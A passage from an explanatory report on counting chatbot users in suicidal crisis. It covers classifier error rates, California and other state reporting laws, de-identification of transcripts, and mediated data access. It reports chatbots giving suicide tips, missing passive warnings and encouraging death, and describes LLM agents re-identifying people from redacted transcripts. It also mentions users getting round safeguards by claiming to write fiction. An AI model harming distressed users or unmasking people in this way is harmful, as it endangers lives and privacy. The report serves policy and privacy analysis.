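If the specificity is really 94.9%, which also rounds to 95%, the same flags give 0.00023 ÷ 0.819, or about 0.03%, and the estimate falls from 1,500 people per million to about 280. If the specificity is 95.1%, the estimate rises to about 2,700. A sample of 370 conversations is far too small to reveal an error of a tenth of a percentage point. With 331 non-cases in the sample, chance alone would allow a specificity anywhere from about 92% to 97%.

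The correction can give an impossible result. Applied to the WildChat study's 4.90%, with the published sensitivity and specificity, it gives a true rate slightly below zero. A classifier that wrongly flagged 5% of all 620,699 conversations would have produced about 31,000 false flags, more than the 30,394 total flags under the broad definition. The false-positive rate was therefore probably lower in the full collection than in the validation sample. The two sets do seem to differ, because the published percentages imply that the classifier flagged about 14% of the sample, compared with 4.90% of the full collection. The study's confidence interval, from 4.84% to 4.95%, is narrow, but it accounts only for chance in which conversations were in the data, not for the classifier's mistakes.

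If a health department tracks changes in the count, a constant error cancels out on average, but random variation in the false positives can still hide a real increase. In a rural county with 10,000 users, 15 might be planning suicide in a normal week. A perfect classifier would count about 15, give or take 4, and if the number doubled to 30, the C2 rule would raise an alert. The classifier in the illustration would flag about 512 people in a normal week, give or take 23, and about 525 after the number of suicidal users had doubled. The department wouldn't notice the increase because it is smaller than the normal weekly variation.

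Reading a sample of the flagged chats is a better remedy than the formula. If company staff read 1,000 of them and found that 600 were true cases, they could multiply the total number of flags by 0.6 to estimate the true cases among them, without knowing the specificity. The people the classifier missed are harder to count. In the illustration, there are 195 of them among almost 949,000 unflagged users, so a reviewer would have to read the chats of about 4,900 people to find one, and almost all of those people would have had nothing to do with suicide.

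### Passive suicidal thoughts

The missed cases are unlikely to be random. Clinicians distinguish active suicidal thoughts, in which a person considers killing themselves, from passive ones, such as wishing not to wake up. In *Mandating "Evidence-Based" Suicide Detection in Chatbots*, an article for the Future of Privacy Forum, a think tank, Hanson describes pilot studies in which language models responded well to people who stated an intention outright but were inconsistent with passive or ambiguous remarks. In one test, a chatbot took the message "I wonder about death lately, but not how or when it would happen" for a philosophical question and gave no crisis resources.

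*ChatGPT Clinical Use in Mental Health Care*, a review of earlier studies, found similarly uneven results. ChatGPT matched or outperformed mental health practitioners at deciding whether someone had a particular disorder, but its accuracy was limited when it assessed suicide risk. Newer models may have improved, and OpenAI wrote in October 2025 that it wanted its models to attend more closely to indirect signals, but some messages are ambiguous. A person who wonders about death may be suicidal, recently bereaved or reading philosophy, and even a psychiatrist couldn't tell which from that sentence alone.

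A company can avoid the problem by counting only explicit statements, as OpenAI did for its 0.15% figure. This makes the count more reliable and suits request (a), which covers only explicit planning. But it leaves out people at an earlier stage, when help might be easier to give. It would also distort comparisons between groups if, say, older men were more likely to hint than to state a plan.

McBain and colleagues recommend reporting three tiers separately: crisis or high-risk conversations, clinically framed conversations, and broader emotional or interpersonal ones. This would at least stop people from comparing a company's crisis rate with a survey figure that includes everyone who has ever talked to a chatbot about their feelings, though it wouldn't make crisis or high-risk conversations easier to detect.

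### What SB 243 asks for

California was early to require figures from companies. Its governor approved SB 243 on 13 October 2025, two weeks before OpenAI published its estimates. The law requires companies to have a protocol for preventing their companion chatbots from producing suicide or self-harm content. The protocol must include referring users who express suicidal thoughts, suicide or self-harm to a service such as a suicide hotline.

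Section 22603 of the law, in the California Legislature's *Companion chatbots* (2025), sets out the reporting duty. From 1 July 2027, each company must send the state's Office of Suicide Prevention a yearly report containing:

- the number of times it issued a crisis referral in the preceding calendar year
- its protocols for detecting, removing and responding to suicidal ideation by users
- its protocols for prohibiting chatbot responses about suicidal ideation or actions

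The report must contain nothing else, and no personal information. The Office will post data from it online.

One number per company per year reveals almost nothing about any individual, but it also says little about public health. A referral is something the chatbot does, so counting referrals counts neither people nor crises. Consider four invented users:

| User | In distress? | Referrals |
|---|---|---|
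| The school bus driver, who sees the notice three times on one night and once on the next | Yes | 4 |
| A man who writes that he wouldn't mind not waking up | Yes | 0 |
| A novelist drafting a suicide scene over a week | No | 6 |
| A student asking why Ophelia drowned | No | 1 |

The company would report 11 referrals, of which 4 went to someone in distress. If it showed the notice only once per conversation, the total would fall even though nothing about the users had changed. The law doesn't define a notification either. One company might count only the banners its software displays, while another also counts every reply in which the chatbot suggests calling 988, the American crisis line.

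Better detection can raise or lower the total. If an update allowed the chatbot to recognise the man's remark, he would get a referral and the total would rise, although he was no worse than before. In the illustration with a million users, raising sensitivity from 87% to 95% would flag 120 more people. Referrals would fall if a chatbot got better at recognising fiction, but also if it got worse at detecting distress. A newspaper that ranked companies by their referrals might therefore list the chatbot that was best at detecting distress as the most dangerous. Having more users would also raise the total, and the report has no field for the number of users.

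The law requires companies to use "evidence-based methods for measuring suicidal ideation" but doesn't require them to report the measurement. A company could perhaps include its classifier's sensitivity and specificity in the description of its detection protocol, and the Office could encourage this, but the section doesn't clearly require it. Hanson adds that the Future of Privacy Forum knows of no scalable and highly accurate way to predict an individual's intent to self-harm outside clinical settings, which leaves companies unsure what regulators will accept as evidence-based.

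The section also doesn't state whether a company should count referrals to all users or only to those in California. It covers only companion chatbots, which the law defines as systems that can meet a user's social needs and sustain a relationship over time. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection wrote that general-purpose models such as ChatGPT and Gemini can fall within this definition, but a company might argue that its product doesn't.

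Reports under SB 243 give a health department none of the data sought in the invented request. They contain no weekly or county figures for request (a), and no count or description of harmful replies for request (b). If a chatbot encouraged someone to die and then displayed the hotline number, the report would include the referral but not the encouragement.

### A bill to count crisis statements

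AB 1988, proposed in 2026, came closer to counting crises. It would require companies to detect each "credible crisis expression", meaning a statement that reasonably indicates, in context, an intent or desire to harm oneself or others. After the first such statement, the chatbot would warn the user and give details of the 988 line. After a second within 72 hours, the chatbot would pause its replies until a human moderator had reviewed the conversation. From January 2028, companies would report yearly to the Office of Suicide Prevention on all crisis expressions detected, the duration and conditions of each pause, and any action they took in response.

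The bill changed considerably in the Assembly. The California Board of Behavioral Sciences' *Companion Chatbots* (2026) reproduces the amended text with its deletions. In the original version, the pause lasted 20 minutes and nobody had to review the chat. The April amendments added the moderator, whose review could also be used to check the classifier. If moderators recorded how often a pause was a mistake, the reports could include something close to a positive predictive value. However, the bill would require moderators to record only the basis for their next action.

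The count could include many crisis expressions from one person, and it would combine threats against other people with suicidal intent unless companies separated them. It would mostly leave out passive suicidal thoughts, since the definition requires an intent or desire to cause harm. It's also unclear how much companies would have to report. The text refers to "all credible crisis expressions detected", which could mean a total or a list of incidents, while the committee's analysis describes a report about the pauses.

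False flags would do more harm under AB 1988 than under SB 243, because they would interrupt people's conversations and send some of them to a moderator. With the error rates in the illustration, about 39 of every 40 flagged users would get the warning by mistake. CCIA (2026), a trade association for technology companies, opposed the bill unless legislators amended it, partly on privacy grounds. It argued that the bill's prescriptive rules could prevent companies from adapting their safety practices as guidance and technology change.

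AB 1988 passed the Assembly, but its author, Gail Pellerin, had its Senate committee hearings cancelled three times in June 2026, according to GovBuddy's bill-tracking page *AB 1988* (2026). The bill had not passed the Senate by early July.

### Adam's Law

SB 1119 became law on 10 September 2026. It is named after Adam Raine, a Californian teenager who died by suicide in 2025 after receiving tips from ChatGPT, according to Lecher (2026), in *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media*. The full text, in GovBuddy's *SB 1119* (2026), keeps the referral duty that SB 243's count depends on and does not change the count. Its new rules concern users under 18.

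From July 2027, a company that determines there is a credible and imminent threat of suicide or self-harm by a child must notify a parent whose account is linked to the child's, give the child a streamlined way to reach a crisis line, or both. If it has notified a parent, or knows that a child has died or seriously self-harmed because of the conversations, it must keep any record that indicates self-harm or a risk of it for at least three years, in an exportable form. This comes close to requiring an incident log for children, and it partly solves the problem of deleted chats, though only for cases the company has recognised. The law does not require companies to send these records to a health department.

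The law also requires companies to let third parties report incidents involving a child's safety, and by January 2028 the state's Attorney General must set up a public system for complaints about companion chatbots. The public system resembles those that collect reports of drug side effects. It could produce the kind of detail that request (b) needs, since a family that has the transcript could describe what the chatbot wrote. But as with the Human Line Project's archive, nobody could use the complaints to estimate how common the harm is.

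Independent auditors will examine the larger companies' compliance, with the first audits due by January 2029 for chatbots already on the market. The full reports that the Attorney General receives will be confidential, but companies must publish a high-level summary. *Companion chatbots* (2026), a July analysis by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, describes an earlier version of the bill that would have given qualified researchers a way to obtain anonymised, aggregated audit data and required a yearly report from the Attorney General. Legislators dropped both provisions, along with one that would have let people see the incidents others had reported to a company.

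### Other states

According to Hanson, nearly a dozen states now require companion chatbot companies to detect suicidal or self-harm content and refer users to help. Most of these laws also require reporting. Like California's law, they typically require companies to send aggregate figures on referrals to a state agency or publish them on their websites, so the figures have the same weaknesses. Hanson points out that they will be too low wherever chatbots fail to recognise passive suicidal thoughts, and that too many false reports could overwhelm the agencies that receive them.

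The laws differ in when and how companies must respond. Oregon's SB 1546 extends detection to "intent" to self-harm, which companies may have to infer from indirect signals. Connecticut's SB 5 requires "clinical best practices and expertise" in the response, while several other states require evidence-based methods. Washington, Oregon, New Hampshire and California let individuals sue companies under their laws, which may encourage companies to refer anyone who might conceivably be at risk. Washington and Connecticut also restrict what companies may do with inferences about a person's health.

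These differences make it risky to compare states. If Oregon reported twice as many referrals per user as Connecticut, there might be more distress in Oregon, Oregon might define distress more broadly, or a company might have lowered its classifier's threshold there after a lawsuit. A company could remove some of the ambiguity by using one definition across the country, but it would still have to publish the number of users in each state.

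## Why removing names does not make a transcript anonymous

A health department that wants details of harmful replies, as in request (b), could ask for the transcripts themselves, and the company could offer to remove the names first. How well this protects users depends on what else they wrote.

A full name, an email address or a phone number is a direct identifier, which can normally identify someone on its own. Other details identify someone only in combination. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the EU's privacy regulators, gives the example in its *Guidelines 02/2026 on Anonymisation* (2026) of a street where many people are wearing black suits and many are walking dogs, but only one person is doing both.

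Precise details single out far more people than vague ones. HHS's *Guidance Regarding Methods for De-identification of Protected Health Information* (2012) cites an estimate that year of birth, sex and the first three digits of a zip code are a unique combination for about 0.04% of US residents. With the full date of birth and all five digits of the zip code, the figure is over 50%.

### One message with the names removed

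Suppose the company masks the names in the school bus driver's transcript, which includes this message:

> I'm the only one driving the late bus out of [TOWN] since the flood took the bridge. [NAME] turns 16 the Saturday after Thanksgiving. I'll do the party at the firehouse and then I'm done.

With invented but plausible numbers, a stranger could narrow down the author like this:

| What the stranger works out | People who still fit |
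|---|---|
| The author drives a school bus in this state | 9,000 |
| A flood destroyed a bridge in the author's town this autumn, which only two local newspapers reported | 14 |
| The author has a teenage daughter | 3 |
| The daughter turned 16 on 28 November, the date on a relative's public photos of a party at a firehouse | 1 |

The company masked the town's name, but readers can work it out from the flood. The driver's ex-husband could recognise her without searching for anything, because he knows where she works and when his daughter was born. Her neighbours know about the bus, the bridge and the party, so they could recognise her too and learn from the transcript that she plans to die after the party.

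The company would also have to edit the chatbot's replies. Chatbots often repeat what users tell them, so a reply might mention the firehouse even if the company had cut it from the driver's message.

### HIPAA's two routes

A health department might ask the company to meet HIPAA's de-identification standard, even though the law doesn't ordinarily bind chatbot companies. The company can meet the standard in two ways.

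Under the "safe harbor" method, the company would remove 18 types of identifier relating to the user or to the user's relatives, employers and household members. They include:

- names
- places smaller than a state, except for the first three digits of a zip code if the area they cover has more than 20,000 people
- every part of a date except the year, and exact ages over 89
- phone, fax, Social Security, medical record, health plan, account and licence numbers
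- email, web and IP addresses
- vehicle and device identifiers, fingerprints, voice prints and full-face photographs
- any other unique identifying number, characteristic or code

The company must also have no "actual knowledge" that someone could use the remaining information to identify a person.

Under the list, the company would remove "the Saturday after Thanksgiving" from the driver's message. The list doesn't mention jobs, floods, parties or the ages of teenagers, so the company would have to remove those only if they counted as a unique characteristic or if it knew they would identify her. HHS's examples are much more obvious, such as a patient whose record describes them as the former president of the state university, or one who gave birth to so many babies at once that newspapers covered it. HHS also allows a hospital to keep "Newark, NJ" in a patient's notes if it isn't clear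 what the words refer to.

Actual knowledge means clear and direct knowledge, and HHS does not think that knowing about re-identification studies is enough by itself. A company that used software to strip identifiers from a million transcripts might therefore meet this condition partly because nobody read the results. But HHS warns that a doctor's narrative of a patient's history or lifestyle may contain enough context to identify the patient, and chat transcripts contain a lot of this kind of detail.

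The other route is expert determination. Someone with suitable statistical or scientific experience must determine and document that there is only a very small risk that an anticipated recipient could identify anyone from the data, alone or combined with other reasonably available information. HHS sets no numerical threshold for "very small". This route suits transcripts better because the expert can consider any detail, including the bridge.

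An expert's determination depends on how hard the expert thinks it would be to connect the data to a name. HHS explains that this takes distinctive data, a source that contains names, and a way to match the two. In an example from its 2012 guidance, voter lists were free in North Carolina but cost more than $15,000 in Wisconsin, so an expert might consider the same health data riskier in North Carolina. Some experts put a time limit on their determinations because technology and public information change.

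Once data meet the standard by either route, HIPAA no longer restricts what anyone does with them. It doesn't require the recipient to sign an agreement, though the company could insist on one.

### The European Board's three tests

The EDPB adopted its draft guidelines on 7 July 2026 to update a 2014 opinion, and invited comments until 30 October, according to Lewis Silkin's *Schrödinger's data* (2026). The guidelines interpret EU law, so they wouldn't govern a request about American users. Their three tests are still useful here because they concern what a reader could do with the data, so they apply to any detail in a transcript. The EDPB considers data anonymous if they pass all three.

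| Test | Data pass if | The driver's message |
|---|---|---|
| No Record Isolation | nobody's record has a unique combination of details | Fails, because no other user in the file drives that bus |
| No Linkage | nobody can connect a record to other information about the same person | Fails, because the flood and the party match a news report and some photos |
| No Inference | nobody can use the data to draw a specific and meaningful conclusion about an identifiable person | Fails, because a reader who recognises her can conclude that she is suicidal |

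Sidley's *EDPB Publishes Draft Guidelines on Anonymisation* (2026) notes that data can fail the linkage test even when the links are only probabilistic.

For the inference test, a conclusion is "meaningful" if it could affect the person's rights or interests and couldn't have been reached from general knowledge without the data. If a survey finds that green is a popular colour, guessing that a man called Connor likes green isn't a meaningful inference, because the guess doesn't depend on any data about him. But if the driver asks the chatbot about missing a dose of her lithium, a reader who has recognised her can infer that she is probably being treated for bipolar disorder, even if she never mentions the disorder.

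Almost any long transcript will fail the isolation test, since no two people have the same conversation. The EDPB then also requires checking whether someone could use the unique record to pick out the person, by means they are reasonably likely to use. The likelihood of this must be insignificant, but it doesn't have to be zero.

Whether data is anonymous can depend on who has it. The EDPB describes a research institute with strong security that holds a table of patients' diagnoses, sexes, birth years and partial postcodes. A patient's friend might be able to find that patient's row, but the institute concludes that the table is extremely unlikely to reach anyone who knows the patients. The driver's transcript is riskier than a row in that table because it contains enough detail for a stranger to identify her. But far fewer people could try to identify her if the transcript stayed in a secure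 institute than if it were on a public website.

The European Data Protection Board (EDPB) does not treat a contract that forbids re-identification as equivalent to a legal ban, because the parties can revise or ignore it. It also warns against assuming that nobody would want to identify people, since motives change and identification can happen by accident. It expects AI agents, which can search and act over many steps, to reduce the time and cost of identifying people.

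### The motivated intruder

*How do we ensure anonymisation is effective?*, guidance from the UK's Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), recommends starting with a "motivated intruder" test, in which an organisation asks whether a determined outsider could identify anyone. According to Boyes Turner's *Data anonymisation*, the test assumes that the outsider is reasonably competent, has access to resources such as the internet, and uses investigative techniques such as questioning people who may know the person being identified. The ICO adopted the guidance in March 2025 and is now reviewing it because of a new data law.

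An intruder could try to identify the bus driver by reading the local papers and phoning the firehouse to ask who had booked it for a sixteenth birthday. This might take an afternoon. A company could hire someone to try the same thing on a sample of transcripts before releasing the rest. It would learn more from this than from checking the transcripts against a list.

Someone hired to test whether users can be identified from a transcript wouldn't know what a user's ex-husband knows. The UK Information Commissioner's Office (ICO) tells organisations to also consider what family, friends, colleagues and doctors might recognise. This is hard to test because the company would have to find people who know the user and show them the transcript.

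### From AOL to AI agents

In August 2006 the internet company AOL published about 20 million searches by some 650,000 people for researchers to use. It had replaced each person's name with a number. Within days, New York Times reporters identified a 62-year-old woman from the searches listed under her number, which included some for services in a small Georgia town and for people with a particular surname. AOL withdrew the file, but others had already copied it.

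A search for a local landscaper reveals little until someone can connect it to the same person's other searches. AOL made that possible by labeling each user's searches with a number. A company releasing chatbot transcripts would have to decide whether to do the same. Numbering users would let reviewers see what a user had told the chatbot in earlier conversations, which they might need in order to understand a harmful reply. It would also let anyone trying to identify that user search all of those conversations for clues.

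Netflix published film ratings by 500,000 subscribers in the same year, and researchers identified some of the subscribers by comparing those ratings with public ones on the Internet Movie Database. The ratings were structured data, whereas ordinary text usually required a person to read it, pick out clues and look for a match, as the reporters did. Language models can now do much of this work.

Li (2026), in *Agentic LLMs as Powerful Deanonymizers*, tested whether people could be identified from interviews that Anthropic had made public in December 2025 after redacting some details. An AI interviewer had asked 1,250 professionals, including 125 scientists, how they used AI. Li used a language model to find the 24 transcripts from scientists that mentioned published work, then used an agent with web search to look for the publications. The agent reported high confidence in its matches for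 seven transcripts. Li checked them by hand and judged six of the matches correct. Each attempt took about four minutes and cost less than 50 cents.

Some of the six scientists had discussed a thesis, which has a single author, whereas a paper with several authors would only have narrowed the search. Several had revealed details gradually, in response to follow-up questions. A chatbot that asks a distressed user what has been going on at home could draw out identifying details in the same way.

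When Li reported the results, Anthropic called the redaction "an additional courtesy, not a privacy safeguard". It said that participants had consented to the release of their raw transcripts, and that it had advised them not to share identifying information if they wanted to stay anonymous. People who tell a chatbot about a suicide plan have not been given that advice.

In *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, Lermen, Paleka and colleagues (2026) studied 338 users of Hacker News, a technology forum, whose identities were known because their profiles linked to their LinkedIn pages. They removed the links and other direct identifiers, summarised what each person had posted, and gave the summary to an agent with web search. The agent correctly identified 226 users (67%). It named the wrong person 25 times, so 90% of the names it gave were correct, and it mostly declined to answer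 in the remaining cases. Each profile cost between $1 and $4 to process.

The same team tried to identify 33 of the scientists in Anthropic's interviews. The agent named 11, and the researchers judged 9 of the names correct. These results partly repeat Li's, since both studies drew on the same 125 transcripts. Neither study had the scientists' real names to check its results against.

Lermen and colleagues also studied an attacker who already has a list of candidates. Their language-model method matched 45.1% of Hacker News accounts to the right LinkedIn profile, with 99% of its matches correct. A method adapted from the Netflix research matched 0.1% at the same accuracy. An employer or insurer that obtained a file of transcripts would be in a similar position, because it has a list of its own staff or customers.

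In *AgentDoxx*, Wen and Li (2026) went through all 1,250 of Anthropic's interviews. They kept a match only if repeated agent runs agreed on the same person, which left 43, or 3.4% of the interviews. They could not confirm every match or count the people the agents had missed.

Wen and Li then tested models on people whose identities were known. They generated 822 artificial interviews based on real people who had described themselves on a Reddit question-and-answer forum and linked to web pages about their work. They removed direct identifiers and tried 15 model configurations, and the five strongest each identified 47.0% to 48.3% of the interviewees. Three models that anyone can download identified 15% to 28% without searching the web, using what they had learned in training. Blocking web access in a research environment would therefore not stop a model running there from identifying some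 people.

An analyst might also identify someone without meaning to. When the researchers instructed models to protect the interviewees' privacy, many stopped giving names. But in 37% of the cases where a model withheld the name, the name had already appeared in its search results. If an epidemiologist asked a chatbot with web search to summarise a transcript, the chatbot's search results could likewise include the name of the person in the transcript.

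### What masking leaves behind

Wen and Li tried several ways of editing 143 of the artificial interviews and tested 12 model configurations on each version. The transcripts contained no personal names to begin with. On average, the models identified this share of the interviewees:

| Editing method | Average share identified |
|---|---|
| No further editing | 75.1% |
| Software masks named entities, such as organisations and places | 62.0% |
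| Software masks named entities and a model paraphrases the text | 45.9% |
| Software removes passages that a specially trained model considers identifying | 35.1% |
| A model replaces identifying details with plausible false ones | 34.2% |

After the software had masked the named entities, at least one model could still identify the interviewee in 85.3% of the transcripts. The researchers had chosen only transcripts that at least one model could identify before the masking, so this figure isn't an estimate for transcripts in general. But it does show that masking protected few of these interviewees. The software changed only 0.42% of the characters and left phrases that described a person's role, project and years of work.

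False details prevented every model from identifying the person in 44 of the 143 transcripts. In other transcripts, some models noticed contradictions, took them for transcription errors and named the right person anyway. False details would also damage a health record. Changing the bus driver's job to cook might do no harm, but changing the drug in a case like Bowen Wan's would hide what went wrong.

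These experiments assumed that the software found the names it was supposed to find. On real medical notes, it misses many of them. *Institution-Specific LLM Prompting Recovers PHI That De-identification Systems and Their Gold Standards* (Palacios, Neeley and colleagues, 2026) reports a test of de-identification software on 100 notes from the cancer service of a children's hospital in Texas. (PHI is protected health information, HIPAA's term for identifiable health data.) Human annotators had marked 5,322 identifiers in the notes. Two systems built for the task caught 75.9% and 80.1% of them, although one of the systems normally also uses a list of each patient's details, which it did not have in this test.

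The best general-purpose language model caught 96.0% of identifiers, missing about two per note. Many of these were local shorthand, such as "TCH" for Texas Children's Hospital, or building names. When the researchers listed such categories in their instructions, the model caught most of the identifiers it had missed.

The human annotators had also missed some identifiers. The language models redacted 414 items that the annotators hadn't marked, and an expert who reviewed 49 of them confirmed that all were identifiers. Those 49 came from the notes with the most disagreement, so the rest may not all be identifiers. But a company that measured its software against human annotations could overestimate the share of identifiers it had removed.

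Chatbot users also have local shorthand, and it varies more than the shorthand in one hospital. The driver might write that she parked "up at the cut" or that "the plant" had laid off her brother. Palacios and colleagues could give a model examples from a single institution, but nobody could collect them for every town whose residents use a national chatbot.

### People with public profiles

The people in these experiments were easier to trace than most chatbot users would be. The Hacker News users had posted links to their CVs, and Lermen and colleagues acknowledge that the edited profiles are much easier to identify than most pseudonymous accounts. Everyone behind the artificial interviews had volunteered to answer questions publicly on Reddit. Scientists publish detailed accounts of their projects under their own names, and the interviews encouraged people to talk about their work.

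In the artificial interviews, the risk of identification depended heavily on occupation. Counting only confident answers, the models identified an average of 51% of professors but only 6% of actors. A school bus driver, for example, has no list of publications that could help identify them. The researchers did not verify a match for 1,207 of Anthropic's 1,250 real interviews.

For these reasons, it is unreasonable to expect agents to identify half the people in a file of crisis transcripts. We don't know the right figure, because none of these experiments used conversations about crises. The 3.4% rate could be too high, since most people in crisis have not written about it publicly. It could also be too low, since people in crisis tell chatbots about family, illness and money, which the Anthropic interviews were not designed to cover.

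Crises leave public traces, including news stories, court records, obituaries and fundraising pages. Palacios and colleagues cite research that used only news reports to match 35 of 81 named patients to their Washington State hospital discharge records, which contained no names or addresses. All 81 patients had been in the news, so the proportion would be much lower for patients in general, but some of the people in an incident log will also have been in the news.

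The experiments also measured only what a stranger's software could find online. They did not measure how often a husband, a colleague or a neighbour would recognise someone from a transcript, which may be the greater risk for a person with no public profile.

The risk of identification grows after a transcript is released. Li points out that more scientists will become identifiable as they publish the work they described. In the driver's case, a relative might post the party photos a year after the release. Withdrawing the file wouldn't remove the copies other people had already made, as AOL discovered.

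### The most recognisable person

Suppose the 3.4% rate applied to a release of 10,000 crisis transcripts. About 340 people would be vulnerable to this kind of search. A health department might consider that a good result, given what it could learn about suicide, but one could argue that a health release must protect even its most recognisable person, because those 340 people get no benefit from everyone else's safety.

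The European Data Protection Board considers a dataset anonymous only if the risk of re-identification is insignificant for every person in it, and counts an attack as successful even if it works on just one person. American guidance is less explicit, but the Department of Health and Human Services expects an expert to look for the record most vulnerable to identification, so a low average risk wouldn't be enough if one patient were easy to identify.

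HHS accepts a very small risk that someone will be recognised, and the ICO tells organisations that they can disregard purely hypothetical risks. People in the same file can also have different levels of protection, as long as the risk is insignificant for all of them. If "protect the most recognisable person" meant removing all risk, a department could publish little beyond national totals, and even those can sometimes reveal facts about individuals.

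The EDPB makes another exception, for attacks that produce one correct answer among many wrong ones when the attacker can't tell which is correct. In its example, someone estimates the salary of every employee in a large organisation and gets one right, but doesn't know whose. This exception doesn't clearly cover agents that often name the wrong person, because Wen and Li found that the models' confidence was often a good guide to which names were correct. For six configurations, only 18% to 45% of all the names suggested were correct, but 89% to 97% of those given with high confidence were.

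The company could protect the most recognisable people by leaving them out, which HHS lists as an acceptable technique. This would do little harm to request (a), since counting suicidal users doesn't require unusual transcripts. For request (b), it could remove the cases that matter most. Bowen Wan's conversations would be recognisable from her epilepsy, the drug and the date of her death, because her parents' lawsuit has been in the news. Reviewers could also learn more from her conversations than from a hundred ordinary transcripts in which the chatbot failed to mention a crisis line. Her parents have chosen to make the case public, but other families in a similar position may not want to.

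The company would also struggle to know which users to leave out. An expert can check a table for someone identifiable, such as the only 91-year-old in a county, but a particular reader might recognise almost any phrase in a transcript, and the company doesn't know what each reader knows.

The alternative is to keep the driver's transcript but cut it until nobody could recognise her. That would mean removing the bus, the bridge, the firehouse, the birthday and the chatbot's references to them. A reviewer would be left with something like "the user describes a plan to die after a family event, and the chatbot offers help with the event". That is enough to show that the chatbot missed a warning, but not to judge whether "then I'm done" was clear enough in context that the chatbot should have detected it.

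## Sharing grouped results while the chats stay with the company

A company that can't anonymize the driver's transcript without making it useless could keep the transcript and answer questions about it instead. Under this arrangement, called mediated access, the health department would write the questions, the company would run them on its own computers, and the department would receive only results about groups of users. Nobody outside the company would read the driver's words, but a result about a group can still reveal something about one person in it.

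### Minimum group sizes

The simplest safeguard is small-count suppression, which health departments already use. K-anonymity, which Latanya Sweeney described in 2002, applies the same idea to files with one row per person. A file is k-anonymous if every row matches at least k − 1 others on the details an outsider might already know, such as county, age and sex.

Suppose the company sends the department one row for each user in its incident log. The bus driver is the only woman in her forties from her county, so anyone who knows her sex, age and county can find her row. The company could merge her county with three neighbouring ones and widen the age band to 30–49. If eleven other women then match her, and every other row has at least as many matches, the file is k-anonymous with k = 12.

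This may still not protect her. If all twelve rows are labelled "suicidal planning", a colleague who knows only that the chatbot once gave her a crisis line can learn why without working out which row is hers. K-anonymity hides which row belongs to a person, but not what all the matching rows have in common. It is also of little use for transcripts because no two are alike.

### Working out a hidden figure

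Withholding a small group doesn't help if readers can calculate its size. Anthropic gives the example of sorting 100 conversations by how frustrated the user was. The published result is 70% low and 29% medium, with the "high" figure withheld because the group is too small. Since every conversation falls into one of the three groups, a reader can subtract 70 and 29 from 100 to find that one conversation was "high".

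Anthropic doesn't consider this a privacy harm unless it leads to a disclosure about an identifiable person or small group. That seems reasonable for frustration among 100 strangers, but less so for suicidal intent among 100 users in one small town, where people could guess which user was suicidal.

Rounding gives some protection in larger groups. If the same whole-number percentages described 1,000 conversations, the hidden group could contain anywhere from 2 to 20. The company could also withhold the "medium" figure to protect one person, but readers would then lose a result about 29 people.

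Subtracting one answer from another can also expose someone. Suppose the department asks how many users in a county described a suicide plan this week, and the answer is 23. It then asks for the same count without people who drive for a living, and the answer is 22. Both figures are above a minimum of ten, but together they reveal that one driver described a suicide plan. To prevent this, the company would have to check each new question against every answer it had already given, including answers to other agencies that might share their results.

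### From one conversation to a group

Anthropic has published the most detailed account of a system for mediated access. Tamkin, McCain and colleagues (2024), in *Clio*, described how it finds patterns in Claude conversations without anyone reading them. The company has since renamed it Anthropic Insights. Applied to the bus driver's conversation, it would work like this:

1. Claude reads the conversation and answers a question about it, such as what the user wanted. Its instructions are to leave out names, places and other identifying details. The answer might be "The user wanted help planning a family party and mentioned a plan to die afterwards."
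2. Software turns the answer into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, then groups it with answers whose numbers are similar.
3. The system drops groups with too few conversations or too few accounts. It checks both because one person could have had all the conversations.
4. Claude reads a sample of the answers in each remaining group and writes a title and a short description, again without private information.
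5. A model rates each description for privacy and removes any that could identify a person or a small group.

The researcher sees the title, the description and the size of the group. For a question with fixed choices, the system just counts the answers, so the department could phrase request (a) as a yes-or-no question about whether the user described an explicit plan for suicide. Processing 100,000 conversations cost about $49 at 2024 prices.

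Tamkin and colleagues tested the safeguards on 5,000 conversations. A model judged that about 10% of the conversations contained private information, compared with 1.5% of the individual summaries and none of the group descriptions. The model was right 98% of the time on a separate set of 1,237 descriptions. However, the researchers had created the unsafe descriptions by adding invented private details to safe ones, so this test covered only the kinds of leak they thought to add.

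They chose this approach because k-anonymity and differential privacy are hard to apply to rich written descriptions. They also warn that the system can't find rare events, such as a single case of extreme misuse. If only one user had a conversation like Bowen Wan's, the system would drop it or put it in a broader group about medication, whose description would probably omit the tapering schedule.

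### The 2026 pilot

In August 2026, Anthropic reported on a pilot in which three outside groups used the system for their own studies. Anthropic believes these were the first public, independent studies by external researchers on an AI company's usage data (Anthropic, 2026). A Stanford lab studied how people divide work with Claude, and an Oxford lab studied how people feel while using it. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, studied how much time Claude saves programmers.

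According to Anthropic's *Appendix to “Enabling independent research on how people use Claude”* (2026), the partnerships began in February. The researchers wrote their questions, and Anthropic's staff helped adapt them for the system. Each group then tested its questions on WildChat, the public collection of transcripts, and could revise them once more. After a legal and privacy review, Anthropic ran each study on about 250,000 conversations from April and May. It left out business customers, and METR's study of Anthropic's programming tool included only users who had agreed to let the company train on their data.

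The researchers never saw a conversation. Anthropic's staff also read every group's title and description before sharing it, and removed or edited a small share:

| Study | Groups removed or edited | Conversations in those groups |
|---|---|---|
| Stanford | 1.9% | 4.28% |
| Oxford | 3.33% | 3.85% |
| METR | 1.8% | 2.96% |

The Oxford figures omit one question because Anthropic withheld its results, suspecting that bad wording had made them misleading. Anthropic shared most descriptions of misuse but withheld those that explained how users had got around Claude's safeguards. It gave the researchers a reason for each change. A health department might need the withheld descriptions. If people in crisis were obtaining details of suicide methods by claiming to write fiction, that would be the most useful finding in the study, but it could be withheld because it describes a way around a safeguard.

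The contracts let Anthropic review the work on four grounds: users' privacy, information that could help people break its usage policies, its own confidential information, and the accuracy of the research. It asked for some corrections to descriptions of its methods but had no right to change findings it disliked. But Anthropic chose the partners, all of whom it already knew, and made the final decision about which results they received. The published results don't show whether these terms would hold if a study found that Claude had contributed to deaths. For example, the Stanford group's finding that more than half of conversations involved people handing Claude tasks with real consequences is interesting but not very damaging to Anthropic.

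The partners had about 60 days to analyse their results. Six months after the pilot began, only Stanford had a full write-up ready to publish. Anthropic calls the process resource-intensive and slow by its own standards. Anthropic's teams refine their questions over several weeks of repeated runs, but every extra run for an outsider would have needed another privacy review. The trial runs on WildChat, intended to solve this problem, only partly did so, because people use WildChat more casually and creatively, and some questions that worked there produced misleading groups with real Claude conversations.

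### Why the summaries can exaggerate harm

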